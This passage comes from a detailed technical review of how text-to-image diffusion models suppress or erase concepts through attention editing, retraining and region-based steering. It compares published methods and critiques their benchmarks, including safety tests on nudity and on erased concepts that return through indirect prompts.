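| Quality of the whole image (lower is better) | 5.98 | 7.35 |

Large differences between attempts, measured in the second row, often mean that random objects are filling the gap. In a user study, people preferred this method 44.9% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the runner-up, LAMA, which isn't a diffusion model. LAMA matched the word "background" equally well, with a score of 23.57, but tended to leave a blur.

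The evidence that evening out the attention prevents similar objects from returning is weaker, because it consists of example pictures. The main measures don't distinguish a copy of a neighbouring object from any other failure. The editing procedure also keeps the background fixed, so the deleted object cannot reappear elsewhere. A refilled area shows content being copied into the place where suppression acts, not moving out of it.

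### What would count as relocation

These studies differ in how closely they bear on whether suppressed content moves.

| Study | What the experiment changed | What it can show about movement |
|---|---|---|
| Ban and colleagues | Timing of a negative prompt | An object can newly appear, but the pictures had no such object to move |
| Mao and Wang | A word's scores, raised inside a box and blocked outside | Objects form in the box more often, but copies elsewhere go uncounted |
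| He and colleagues | A word's weights, multiplied inside a box and set to zero outside | Fewer objects form in the wrong place, with a large boost in the right one |
| Chen and colleagues | A word's attention, moved or drawn into a box | Attention affects position, but an object may not follow it |
| *Attentive Eraser* | Self-attention to a marked area | A similar object can fill the area, but nothing outside it can change |

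None of these studies suppresses a word only in its prominent region and then counts how often the object appears elsewhere, and no other study seems to have done so. The hypothesis that unwanted content moves away from a suppressed region is reasonable, but it therefore has no direct measurement to support it.

A suitable test would use prompts that name an object with several plausible places in the scene, such as glasses in a picture of a man at a desk. The first run would use no suppression. Researchers would outline every pair of glasses in the finished picture and find the region where the word's attention is strongest. They would then generate the picture again from the same starting noise under four conditions, keeping the suppression on at every layer and step:

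1. Mask "glasses" in the prominent region only.
2. Mask "glasses" in a region of the same size where its attention is weak.
3. Mask "glasses" everywhere.
4. Mask "glasses" and the end-of-text tokens everywhere.

Judges who don't know which condition produced a picture would record whether the glasses had gone from the face and whether a new pair had appeared where the first picture had none. Relocation requires both changes. The second experimental condition is needed for comparison because almost any change to the network alters the picture a little, and some of those alterations will add glasses by chance. If new pairs appeared in 10% of pictures under the first condition and 5% under the second, reliably detecting the difference would take about 430 pictures per condition, assuming the pictures are independent samples.

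If new pairs of glasses were equally common in the first two conditions, the disturbance alone would explain them. If they were more common in the first than in the second but disappeared in the third, the word's remaining attention would be the likely source. If they persisted in the third and disappeared in the fourth, that would suggest the end-of-text tokens were the source, although masking so many tokens could also damage the picture enough to remove the glasses.

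## Models retrained to stop attending to a concept, and their side effects

Most of the methods described so far act during image generation, so anyone with the model's code can switch them off. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, give this as a reason to train the suppression into the weights before releasing a model. Later fine-tuning can still bring an erased concept back, as *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) describes. Because the same weights process every prompt, retraining meant to suppress "glasses" may also affect "wine glass" or unrelated words.

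### Training the attention maps down

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, take the most direct approach. They collect a few pictures of the target, such as Elon Musk, add noise to one of them, and run the U-Net on it with a prompt that names him. They then adjust the weights to reduce the loss

L = Σ ‖Aₙ‖²

where Aₙ is the attention map of target token n, and the sum runs over the target's tokens and all cross-attention layers. About 35 repetitions, or half a minute of training, can be enough.

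This loss covers every position and penalizes the highest attention most, but it counts only attention to the target's own tokens. It is equally low whether the freed attention moves to the start token or to end-of-text tokens that also carry information about Elon Musk. It also has no denoising term, so nothing in the training protects the rest of the model. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole U-Net instead of only its cross-attention layers, the model sometimes stopped producing usable images before it had forgotten the target.

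The retrained model usually replaces the weakened concept with something else that the prompt suggests. "James Bond" almost always produced Daniel Craig before the model was trained to forget him, and other Bond actors afterwards. "A photo of a mango" at first produced dogs, because Mango is a common pet name, and produced the fruit after retraining. Zhang and colleagues call this concept correction and present it as a useful feature. But the replacement is hard to predict. In four example pictures from a model trained to forget "naked", one nude man became a group of smiling women, one person disappeared, and two people gained clothes.

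### Cleaning the other tokens first

Lu and colleagues designed their method, MACE, to deal with information about a concept that is held in other tokens. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the final end-of-text token, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore removes this information from the other tokens before it suppresses attention, in the same order as Li and colleagues' method.

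The cleaning step changes the matrix W that turns embeddings into keys, and does the same for values. Take the word "flying" in "an airplane flying". Its embedding e contains some information about the airplane. If "sky" replaces "airplane" in the prompt, the same word has a slightly different embedding, e*. MACE looks for a new matrix W′ that minimizes

Σ ‖W′e − We*‖² + λ Σ ‖W′p − Wp‖²

The first sum makes "flying" behave as it would if the prompt had never mentioned an airplane. The second keeps the keys of other embeddings, p, close to their original values. A formula gives the best W′ without training.

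The second step trains the target's own attention down, but only on the object:

L = Σ ‖Aₙ ⊙ M‖²

The mask M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two maps position by position. For each target, Lu and colleagues generate eight pictures and outline the object with a segmentation tool. They then train a LoRA, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to the key and value matrices.

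A masked penalty doesn't restrict attention outside the mask, so the object could form elsewhere if the penalty is applied during generation. Training should reduce this risk because each layer uses one key matrix for the whole picture. If a change to this matrix weakens attention to the word on eight objects in different positions, it will probably do so everywhere. This prediction is based on the formula rather than on measurements.

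MACE trains mostly on the late denoising steps, when noise is low. In the early steps, portraits of Bill Clinton and Bill Murray look like the same vague face, so a change at that stage would affect both. Lu and colleagues tested this by erasing 100 celebrities at once and counting how often a face recognition tool identified the people in the pictures.

| Version of MACE | Erased celebrities recognized | Other celebrities recognized |
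|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Cleaning step only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| Both steps, all noise levels | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Both steps, mostly low noise levels | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Cleaning the other tokens alone leaves most of the erased celebrities recognizable, and adding the attention loss achieves much of the remaining erasure. Neither this comparison nor Li and colleagues' tests included the attention loss without the cleaning, so it is still unclear whether attention suppression needs the cleaning step.

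### Suppressing groups of concepts

The more concepts a model has to forget, the more damage the training does to what they have in common. After forgetting enough celebrities, Stable Diffusion has trouble drawing a person at all. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* deals with this by grouping related targets, such as jays, macaws and bald eagles, under a broader concept, in this case "bird". Each group shares one LoRA, trained with the loss

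L = ‖A ⊙ M‖² + 0.1 · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (ε − ε̂)‖²

The first term is MACE's attention loss, and the second is ordinary noise-prediction training applied only outside the object. To protect "bird", the method keeps one of the two LoRA matrices fixed, with values that make it barely respond to embeddings of that broader concept.

The test involved erasing 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four sexual terms from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier still found the erased objects in 4.2% of the pictures, compared with 9.2% for MACE. It recognized 65.0% of the objects the model was supposed to keep, compared with 50.6% for MACE. MACE did slightly better on erased celebrities, with 6.3% still recognizable compared with 7.5%.

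The noise-prediction term slightly weakens erasure but helps preserve the other concepts. In a version without the grouping or the fixed matrix, removing the term lowered recognition of the erased concepts from 5.4% to 4.4%, but it also lowered recognition of the kept ones from 67.8% to 60.5%. Part of the apparent improvement in erasure is therefore a general loss of ability.

Attention maps can also be used only to locate the target, as in *Receler* (2023), which adds small "eraser" layers whose output o changes the image features. A mask M marks the positions where the target's attention exceeds a threshold, and the penalty ‖o ⊙ (1 − M)‖² discourages changes anywhere else. This method depends on an accurate map, but it doesn't depend on lower attention removing the content.

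### Does minimizing attention remove the concept?

Forget-Me-Not did poorly in an early outside comparison. When Li and colleagues tested it on cars, it lowered the average detection score only from 0.664 to 0.587, while concept ablation lowered it to 0.094. Concept ablation trains the model so that its output for the target matches its output for a different prompt, for example "cat" instead of "grumpy cat", and doesn't minimize attention maps.

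Lu and colleagues also found that Forget-Me-Not did little, but unlike the other study, they found the same for concept ablation. A classifier recognized an automobile in 95.8% of the pictures before erasure, 95.1% after Forget-Me-Not was used to erase "automobile", and 94.4% after concept ablation was. The two studies used different prompts, measures and possibly settings, and both groups were promoting their own methods, so it is uncertain whether concept ablation works better than Forget-Me-Not.

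Forget-Me-Not's results also depend heavily on the test used, as *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows with a further test.

| Study | What Forget-Me-Not erased | Target before | Target after | Kept concepts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Cars | 0.664 | 0.587 | Not given |
| Lu and colleagues | Ten kinds of object, one per model | 98.6% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
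| Lee and colleagues | 50 celebrities | 91.4% | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* | 30 objects, 30 celebrities, four sexual terms | Not given | 0% | 0% |

In the last test, the model erased everything because it produced mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need manual tuning for each concept, which could explain much of the variation. None of the four tests shows Forget-Me-Not removing most of the target while leaving the rest of the model intact. MACE did much better on the ten kinds of object, with 8.5% of targets and 97.4% of other objects still recognized. So minimizing attention can be part of a method that works, but MACE combines it with cleaned tokens, a mask and a choice of noise levels.

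### Testing erased models with more than one word

A model that no longer draws a car when prompted with "a photo of a car" may still draw one when asked for a small red car. Saha and colleagues built the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark to look for such failures. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 broader classes, such as vehicles and furniture. Prompts can specify an object's size, colour and material, each with three options, or leave out any of them. Using every combination gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total.

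They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 for each method. They then used CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures to identify what each picture contained. The table gives the CLIP results. The last column shows how often an attribute meant for the erased object appeared on another object.

| Method | What it changes | Erased object appears | Kept object appears | Attribute on the wrong object |
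|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | Cross-attention weights, by a formula | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | The same, repeated against prompts that revive the concept | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | Cross-attention weights, partly by minimizing attention | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | Small added modules | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | Weights, trained to steer the noise prediction away from the target | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
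| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

The other three judges gave similar figures, so the erased object still appeared in about 23 to 35% of the pictures across all four judges. These results are far worse than those from Lu and colleagues' test of MACE, and the prompts explain much of the gap. When Saha and colleagues erased "cup" and asked for just a cup, the four methods they report on here produced one less than 10% of the time. Failures became more common as the prompts added attributes. After erasing "bird", for example, all the methods still drew a red bird.

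Erasing a concept also affected related objects. When "cup" was erased, the recognition rate for "wine glass" fell from 91% to between 41 and 47%. Some objects seem easier to erase than they are. Forks still appeared in only 10 to 21% of the pictures after erasure, but CLIP had recognized them in just 37% before it. Teddy bears, which CLIP had recognized in 97%, still appeared in 77% with MACE and 86% with SPM.

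Erasing a broad class did little to stop the model from drawing its members. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced a vehicle 92 to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. The paper states that all the methods were evaded at least 80% of the time in eight of the 11 classes, but its table shows this for only seven. In "accessory" and "electronic", some methods fall above 80% and others below. In "kitchen" and "indoor", the rates were 57 to 66%, so the erasure had a real effect there.

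Methods that change how the model responds to a word, such as "vehicle", are weak against prompts that evoke the concept without using that word, such as "car". In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including with prompts that describe the target without naming it. Most methods did noticeably worse on these prompts. For example, a prompt for a loyal companion with a wagging tail could bring back an erased dog.

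The results also depend on which layers are trained. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced ESD, found that training only the cross-attention layers removed Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt named him, while training the other layers weakened parts of his style across many artists. Lu and colleagues' figures show the same trade-off for objects. When prompts used synonyms for the erased object, it appeared in 31.6% of the pictures with the cross-attention version and 16.3% with the other. But recognition of objects that weren't erased was 97.3% with the cross-attention version and 86.8% with the other.

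Erasing more phrases helps if they are erased one at a time. When Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and all its variants together, couches still appeared. Erasing them one after another worked much better.

### When the attribute stays behind

To measure attribute leakage, Saha and colleagues used prompts that give one object an attribute and add a second object without one, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". They erased the first object and used CLIP to check whether the second had taken on its attribute. The share of pictures in which it had rose from 35.0% before erasure to between 52.1 and 61.1% after it. The paper reports this rise as 17.13% to 26.08%, but these figures are percentage points. Relative to the original rate, the increase is 49 to 74%.

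This is the best available measurement of content that survives as an attribute of another object. In the bench example, the attention map for "wooden" was bright on the bench before the erasure and on the bird afterwards, and the model drew a wooden bird.

One possible explanation is that once the bench is gone, the bird is the only object left for the attribute to apply to. But attributes also leak when the erased object is still in the picture. For one prompt, CLIP still detected a large couch in 58 to 66% of the pictures after "couch" was erased, yet the share with a large donut rose from 32% to between 74 and 83%. The editing may have weakened the link between an adjective and its noun. A useful control would be to give the unedited model the same prompt without the noun and measure how often "wooden" is applied to the bird.

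Saha and colleagues report that size leaks the most, at 67 to 76% after erasure in the four methods they compared, but it was already at 55% before erasure. Colour rose more consistently, from 20% to between 46 and 50%. It is also easier to judge, since a picture rarely shows how big a donut is supposed to be.

### Scattered attention

The benchmark also produced the earlier finding that the erased word's attention map was scattered when erasure failed and concentrated when it worked. Across the methods, the more often the target appeared, the more scattered its attention map was.

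This is a correlation, and the scattered attention may not have caused the erasure to fail. The object may have survived through the end-of-text tokens, leaving its own word with little influence on any particular region. Suppressing those tokens in the failed cases would test this. In the successful cases, the map can stay concentrated after the object is gone because methods such as UCE also change the value vectors, so the word can affect the same region but contribute different content there.

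The result is also weak evidence about attention suppression itself, because MACE is the only one of the six methods that directly minimizes attention. Its side effects fall within the range of the others. The paper also describes its scope confusingly. It limits the study to methods that edit weights by a formula and excludes fine-tuning, but ESD uses fine-tuning and AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder.

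### Can cross-attention edits spare other concepts?

Lee and colleagues argue that the damage to other concepts follows from editing only the cross-attention weights. An edit adds some matrix ΔW to the key or value matrix, so an embedding E changes the result by ΔW·E. They show that the change in a layer's output can't exceed a limit that grows with the size of ΔW·E. If the embeddings of all other concepts form clusters with centres μᵣ and shares πᵣ, then on average

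‖ΔW·E‖² = c · ‖ΔW‖² + Σ πᵣ ‖ΔW·μᵣ‖²

where c reflects how widely the embeddings spread around the centres. An edit strong enough to erase the target needs a large ΔW, and this raises the first term for everything else. The second term can be small if ΔW ignores the directions of the centres, which is roughly what the concept-hierarchy method does for broader concepts such as "bird". The first term remains.

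The proof sets an upper limit on the change, but a high limit doesn't show that a large change occurs. The proof also assumes that embeddings spread equally in every direction. If real embeddings avoid some directions, an edit could use those directions and do less harm.

Concept Pinpoint Eraser multiplies the edit by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole prompt. Suppose an edit changes the target's key by 1, and another word's embedding points 40% in the same direction. Without a gate, that word's key changes by 0.4. If the gate drops to 0.02 because the target is absent, the key changes by only 0.008. Because the gate is computed by comparing tokens with one another, it can be high for "Bill Clinton" and close to 0 for "Bill Murray".

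The training pushes the target's keys and values towards those of a substitute concept, so it doesn't minimize attention maps either. A second loss, the anchoring loss, limits how much the edit changes selected similar concepts. The training also alternates between searching for embeddings that revive the target and blocking them.

Lee and colleagues tested the method by erasing 100 artistic styles. The first two columns give CLIP scores for how well pictures match the named style, and the last shows how often a recognition tool identified celebrities, who were not targets of the erasure.

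| Method | Erased styles (lower is better) | Other styles (higher is better) | Celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 90.9% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 28.2 | 28.9 | 86.5% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 20.9 | 21.2 | 81.4% |
| UCE | 21.3 | 25.7 | 3.7% |
| MACE | 22.6 | 28.6 | 10.8% |
| Concept Pinpoint Eraser | 20.7 | 29.0 | 89.8% |

MACE preserved the other styles but lost nearly all the celebrities. ESD kept most of the celebrities but lost the other styles, and Forget-Me-Not preserved both but erased very little. These results support the argument that an ungated edit harms something, though what it harms depends on the method and on which concepts it was set to protect. When the targets were 50 celebrities, MACE still produced recognizable pictures of 84.6% of the others. Concept Pinpoint Eraser did so for 88.3%, and only 0.4% of its targets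 were still recognizable.

The anchoring loss also contributes to the success. In the celebrity test, removing the gate lowered recognition of the other celebrities from 88.3% to 84.0%, while removing the anchoring loss lowered it to 72.5%. The gate mattered more for artistic styles, which are further from the targets. The style score fell from 29.0 to 25.6 without the gate and to 28.1 without the anchoring loss. The anchoring loss thus seems to protect the target's neighbours, while the gate seems to protect more distant, unlisted concepts.

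Saha and colleagues didn't include Concept Pinpoint Eraser in their benchmark, so its effect on attribute leakage is unknown. A gate that stays closed when the target is absent would offer little protection against leakage in a prompt like "a wooden bench and a bird", which names the target and should open the gate. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a newer method, doesn't use a gate. It fine-tunes the cross-attention blocks directly, with one loss term for erasing the target and another for preserving everything else.

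## Safety tests of steering attention during generation

To avoid the side effects of retraining, several groups have built safety methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and steer each image during generation. Some edit the attention maps, some edit the output of the attention layers, and some locate the unwanted content and change only that region.

Many of the tests use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce nudity, violence and other inappropriate content. A detector called NudeNet counts exposed body parts in the generated pictures. To check for side effects, researchers also generate pictures from ordinary COCO captions and compute two scores. FID compares the pictures with real photographs (lower is better), and the CLIP score measures how well the pictures match their captions (higher is better).

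### Adding the unwanted word with a negative weight

Unsafe pictures often come from prompts that never name the unsafe content. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Growth Inhibitors for Suppressing Inappropriate Image Concepts in Diffusion Models*, note that a safety checker classes only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic. One could instead weaken the token whose attention map most resembles the map of "nude". In their example, the closest match was "on", and weakening it changed the whole figure of a girl, while weakening "girl" changed only her face.

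Their method brings the missing word in from outside. At each cross-attention layer, it computes a second set of maps from the same image features and a separate prompt that contains only "nude". It multiplies the map for "nude" by a negative number and adds it to the prompt's own maps as an extra column, along with the word's value vector. The output at each position becomes

o′ = o − w · a · v

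where o is the normal output, a is the weight of "nude" in the second set of maps, v is its value vector and w sets the strength.

In the earlier three-token example, the total glasses content at one position was 0.58. If the separate map gives "glasses" a weight of 0.4 there, w = 1 lowers the content to 0.18, w = 1.45 lowers it to zero, and w = 3 lowers it to −0.62, which pushes the picture away from glasses. The subtraction can therefore counter content that survives through other tokens, such as the end-of-text tokens or a name like "Charlie Chaplin", as long as their value vectors point in the same direction as the one for "glasses". It can also act anywhere in the picture, because the separate map covers every position.

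The best steering strength varies from picture to picture, so a small network sets it using the average value of the target's attention map in each cross-attention layer at the first step. To train the network for nudity, Chen and colleagues generated pictures from 60 prompts at strengths from 1 to 15 and used GPT-4o to pick the best result for each prompt.

The method removed more nudity than any of its rivals in the paper's main I2P result, which is shown as a chart. The paper gives exact figures for a different set of prompts, which an image-captioning model wrote from pornographic pictures. With these prompts, the method reduced the number of pictures showing exposed body parts by 70 to 72%, depending on prompt length. Safe-CLIP, which retrains the text encoder, reduced it by 62 to 64%, and a negative prompt reduced it by 14 to 16%. On COCO captions, the method had the highest CLIP score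 of those compared, at 26.4. Its FID was 15.5, worse than the 13.6 for SPM, the method from the previous section that adds small trained modules.

In a table by Chen and colleagues, erasing "airplane" also removed the car from 8 to 15% of car pictures. This suggests that the change can affect pictures without the target, although the researchers say it does not affect them and report in their text an effect of at most 5% on unrelated objects. Some effect is expected because the softmax gives the target word a little weight at every position, regardless of what the picture shows there.

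The ablations, which change or remove one part of the method at a time, give little evidence about why it works. Moving the extra column to a different position among the tokens made no difference, but this was certain in advance because the output is a sum over tokens and doesn't depend on their order. A fixed strength of 10 removed more nudity than the small network did but lowered the CLIP score from 27.1 to 26.2. A fixed strength of 5 kept the score but removed less nudity. Neither test compares the target's map with a flat map that subtracts the same amount everywhere, so the results don't show whether the map's shape matters.

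### Rewriting the prompt and strengthening the safe word

Garg and Tiwari (2024), in *Attention Shift*, strengthen a safe word instead of suppressing an unsafe one. A language model, Mixtral, first checks the prompt and rewrites it if necessary, for example changing "a child carrying a machine gun" to "a child carrying a machine toy". The method then multiplies the weight of "toy" by 10. The paper describes this as scaling the word's embedding in one place and its attention map in another, so it isn't entirely clear which is multiplied.

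The tests covered two subjects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, nudity and armed children, each with direct prompts and with indirect ones that avoid the obvious words. The table gives the CLIP similarity between the picture and the original, unsafe prompt, averaged over 100 pictures, so lower is better.

| Prompts | Unmodified | Attention Shift | SPM | Concept ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, direct | 29.6 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 29.0 |
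| Nudity, indirect | 30.3 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
| Armed children, direct | 33.6 | 32.1 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
| Armed children, indirect | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.5 | 29.9 |

The gains are small for armed children, where both retrained models did better. A second score, which predicts how well people would think a picture fits its prompt, moved slightly the wrong way for indirect nudity prompts, from −1.89 to −1.84. Garg and Tiwari also measured how far the pictures were from the unsafe originals and treated a small distance as a sign of good quality, but a method that changed nothing would get the best result on this measure, a distance of zero.

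All these scores measure rewriting and re-weighting together. Rewriting removes the request for a gun, so it alone might account for the whole improvement. Garg and Tiwari show example pictures with the word "clothed" at weights from 1 to 100, where a weight of 1 leaves the attention unchanged, but they don't score the rewritten prompts at that weight. The scores are therefore no evidence that attention steering makes pictures safer. Garg and Tiwari acknowledge that one heavily weighted word can take over the picture. The method also leaves redirection to the language model, which must identify every word that could bring the unsafe content back.

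### Subtracting a concept from the attention output

Once a cross-attention layer has added up what all the tokens contribute, it no longer matters which token supplied the unwanted content. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, make their change at this point, using steering vectors. They compute the vector for a concept in three steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach", and generate both pictures from the same starting noise.
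2. For each cross-attention layer and denoising step, average the output over all positions and all pairs, separately for the prompts with and without the concept.
3. Subtract the average without the concept from the average with it, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is the steering vector s.

They used 210 pairs for nudity and 50 for a character such as Snoopy. During generation, the product o·s measures how much of the concept the output o contains at a given position. The method then computes

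o′ = o − β · max(o·s, 0) · s

With β = 1, this removes the concept exactly. The main tests use β = 2, which reverses the sign of the concept's amount, so 0.5 becomes −0.5. The "max", called clipping, leaves a position unchanged if o·s is negative there, meaning that the output at that position already points away from the concept.

In one SDXL example, o·s for Snoopy was high where the model was drawing Snoopy and low throughout pictures of Pikachu or a dog. This lets the method act only where the concept is present, although Gaintseva and colleagues don't measure how closely the areas of high o·s match the object.

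The table shows results for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first column gives the number of body parts that NudeNet found in images generated from the I2P prompts, so one image can count several times. SAeUron uses a separately trained network to identify features inside the model, then blocks selected ones.

| Method | Body parts detected | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 646 | 14.0 | 31.3 |
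| Forget-Me-Not | 424 | 13.5 | 30.4 |
| MACE | 109 | 13.4 | 29.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 17.2 | 28.1 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 14.4 | 30.9 |
| CASteer without clipping | 12 | 13.3 | 30.7 |
| CASteer with clipping | 7 | 13.0 | 31.1 |

CASteer was much less effective against inappropriate content in general. With a single vector averaged over violence, hate, self-harm and other categories, a different detector flagged 25.6% of the pictures, down from 48.9%. With Receler, the next best method, it flagged 27.0%. For hate alone, several methods did better than CASteer. Nudity may be easier to suppress because it looks similar from one picture to the next, so one direction can represent most of it.

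In tests with cartoon characters, erasing Snoopy with CASteer lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 78.5 to 48.5, but the score for Mickey Mouse also fell, from 74.7 to 70.4. A retraining method called DoCo did almost as well on Snoopy, at 49.1, and left Mickey at 74.4. CASteer did better on prompts that don't name the target. When Mickey was to be erased from prompts such as "a mouse from Disneyland", people judged that CASteer's picture contained less of him than SPM's in 156 of 185 comparisons. SPM's contained less in four, and both methods had removed him in the other 25. DoCo also failed on such prompts in the paper's example pictures, though the survey didn't include it.

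These ablations are more informative than those for Growth Inhibitors. Subtracting the same amount of s at every position hardly removed Snoopy, with scores between 72.7 and 76.5. At the higher of two strengths, it also damaged other pictures, raising the FID for a nudity vector to 55. So the method depends on measuring the concept at each position. Steering the keys and values left Snoopy's score at 62.8, compared with 48.7 for steering the output. (The paper labels this comparison Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the figures match its results for SDXL.) Changes to self-attention and other parts of the network outside cross-attention produced unusable pictures.

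Within each layer, CASteer leaves the attention weights unchanged and edits what they produce, so these results don't show that lowering the weights removes a concept. The test with keys and values doesn't isolate the effect of the weights either, because it changed both where the tokens act and what they add.

Gaintseva and colleagues also prove that, for small changes, editing the output can achieve anything that editing the prompt embeddings can, and usually more. This supports their choice of where to intervene, but it doesn't show that subtracting one averaged direction is the best edit to make there. The best layers to steer also depend on the target. In SDXL, steering only the last 36 cross-attention layers removed Van Gogh's style as well as steering all of them did, but it left Snoopy's score at 57.2, compared with 48.7 when steering all of them.

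In the removal tests, the technique sometimes seems to have added concepts by accident. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version presents it as a way to both add and remove concepts.

### When stronger suppression brings nudity back

Without clipping, the formula multiplies the amount of the concept at every position by 1 − β, so at β = 4 an amount of −0.1 becomes +0.3. Steering can therefore add nudity to a part of the picture that had none. The table shows the number of body parts detected on I2P at different strengths in SDXL and in SANA, a diffusion transformer.

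| β | SANA, no clipping | SANA, clipping | SDXL, no clipping | SDXL, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified) | 91 | 91 | 282 | 282 |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 86 | 89 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 27 | 26 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 | 21 | 2 | 20 | 10 |

Nudity in SANA more than doubles between β = 2 and β = 4 without clipping, but stays at 2 with clipping. This difference supports the explanation above, which Gaintseva and colleagues suggest. The increase without clipping is the clearest case in these safety tests of suppression creating the content it was supposed to remove.

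However, the numbers are small and don't show where the extra body parts appeared. Confirming the explanation would require checking whether the extra parts lie at positions where o·s was negative. The cause is also specific to this formula and unrelated to content moving to another token, and clipping prevents it.

### Finding the region first

Other methods locate the unwanted content while the picture is forming and then change only that area. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Replacer*, and Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Corrector*, make nearly the same change. With M equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, the cross-attention output becomes

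o′ = (1 − M) · o(prompt) + M · o(replacement)

The picture follows a replacement text inside the region and the original prompt everywhere else. For nudity, Concept Corrector uses the replacement "Covered from neck to toe in clothing". No token of the original prompt, including the end-of-text tokens, acts directly inside the region, so the content can't survive there through another token. The replacement also gives the model something to draw, which should make a similar object less likely to fill the gap. *SafeCtrl* (2025), a later method from the Concept Replacer team, also detects a region first and then suppresses the content there.

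Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use attention only to find the region to change. They make the change itself in the noise prediction.

| Method | When it looks for the content | How it finds the region | What it changes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Replacer | About a third of the way through | A copy of the U-Net, trained on a few outlined examples | Cross-attention output |
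| Concept Corrector | After 10 and 30 of 50 steps | The attention map of the target's name | Cross-attention output |
| Example-Based Spatial Guidance | At each step, until it detects the concept | Attention maps for example words and pictures | Noise prediction |

Concept Replacer is the only one of the three with a standard accuracy score for its localiser. With ten training examples, it outlined parts of faces in real photographs with an average IoU of 78.1%. A mask of the right size with that score covers about 88% of its target. With one training example, the average was 70.2%, and the score for clothing was only 38.9%, which matters if the aim is to tell clothes from skin. Zhang and colleagues give these scores only for finished photographs, and show example images but no scores for pictures that are still forming.

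If the localiser finds nothing, Concept Replacer runs exactly like the original model, so it gives no protection when the localiser misses a concept. In the paper's chart of nudity results, Concept Replacer reduces nudity more than ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion, a method similar to a negative prompt. Its FID was 15.2, compared with 14.5 for the unmodified model. The ablations cover the localiser's design and, through example pictures, the timing of the change. They don't include a version that applies the replacement text to the whole picture, so they don't show how much limiting the replacement to a region contributes.

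Concept Corrector checks for unwanted content twice during generation, so the second check can catch what the first missed. Each time, it decodes the current estimate of the finished picture and has an image-reading model examine it. If the first check finds unwanted content, the method changes only the region where attention to the target's name is above average. If the second check finds any, it changes the whole picture, because little time remains. A check at the very start nearly always fails because there is nothing to see yet, but checks from the middle of generation onwards succeed close to 100% of the time.

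These are the percentages of Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures in which detectors found the target. The nudity and shock tests used the I2P prompts that had produced the most extreme pictures.

| Target | Unmodified | Concept Corrector | MACE | Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 61.5% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Shocking content | 95.0% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 42.0% |
| Birds | 89.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 64.0% |
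| Couches | 92.5% | 4.5% | 15.0% | 67.0% |
| Van Gogh's style | 99.5% | 2.0% | 59.0% | 9.0% |
| Monet's style | 99.0% | 3.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |

On ordinary captions, the CLIP score fell from 31.7 to 30.8. MACE scored 31.2, and Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting scored 28.9. The checks raise the time per picture from 2.8 to 8.5 seconds. Simpler detectors reduce this to 4.3 seconds, but Meng and colleagues used the same detectors to score the results, so that version had an advantage in the test.

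### Does acting on the region remove the content?

Meng and colleagues also tried checking only once, at different times, and then changing either the region or the whole picture. The two versions are otherwise identical. The figures are the percentages of pictures that still showed nudity, compared with 61.5% for the unmodified model.

| Steps completed before the check | Region only | Whole picture |
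|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 13.5% | 12.0% |
| 20 | 22.5% | 22.0% |
| 30 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 40 | 52.5% | 53.5% |

This comparison comes close to testing the prominent-region problem, although Meng and colleagues don't present it that way. If suppressing nudity in one region often moved it to another, the version limited to the region should leave much more nudity in the picture than the unrestricted version. The largest difference in that direction is 1.5 percentage points, which is well within chance. The results come in half-point steps, which suggests a test of 200 pictures, so the difference would be three pictures.

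This comparison supports only limited conclusions. Nudity has few places to appear other than on a body, whereas a pair of glasses could appear on a table. A region with above-average attention may also cover much of the picture, and the method fills the region with clothing instead of leaving a gap. Repeating the comparison with birds or couches would be a better test and could use the same code.

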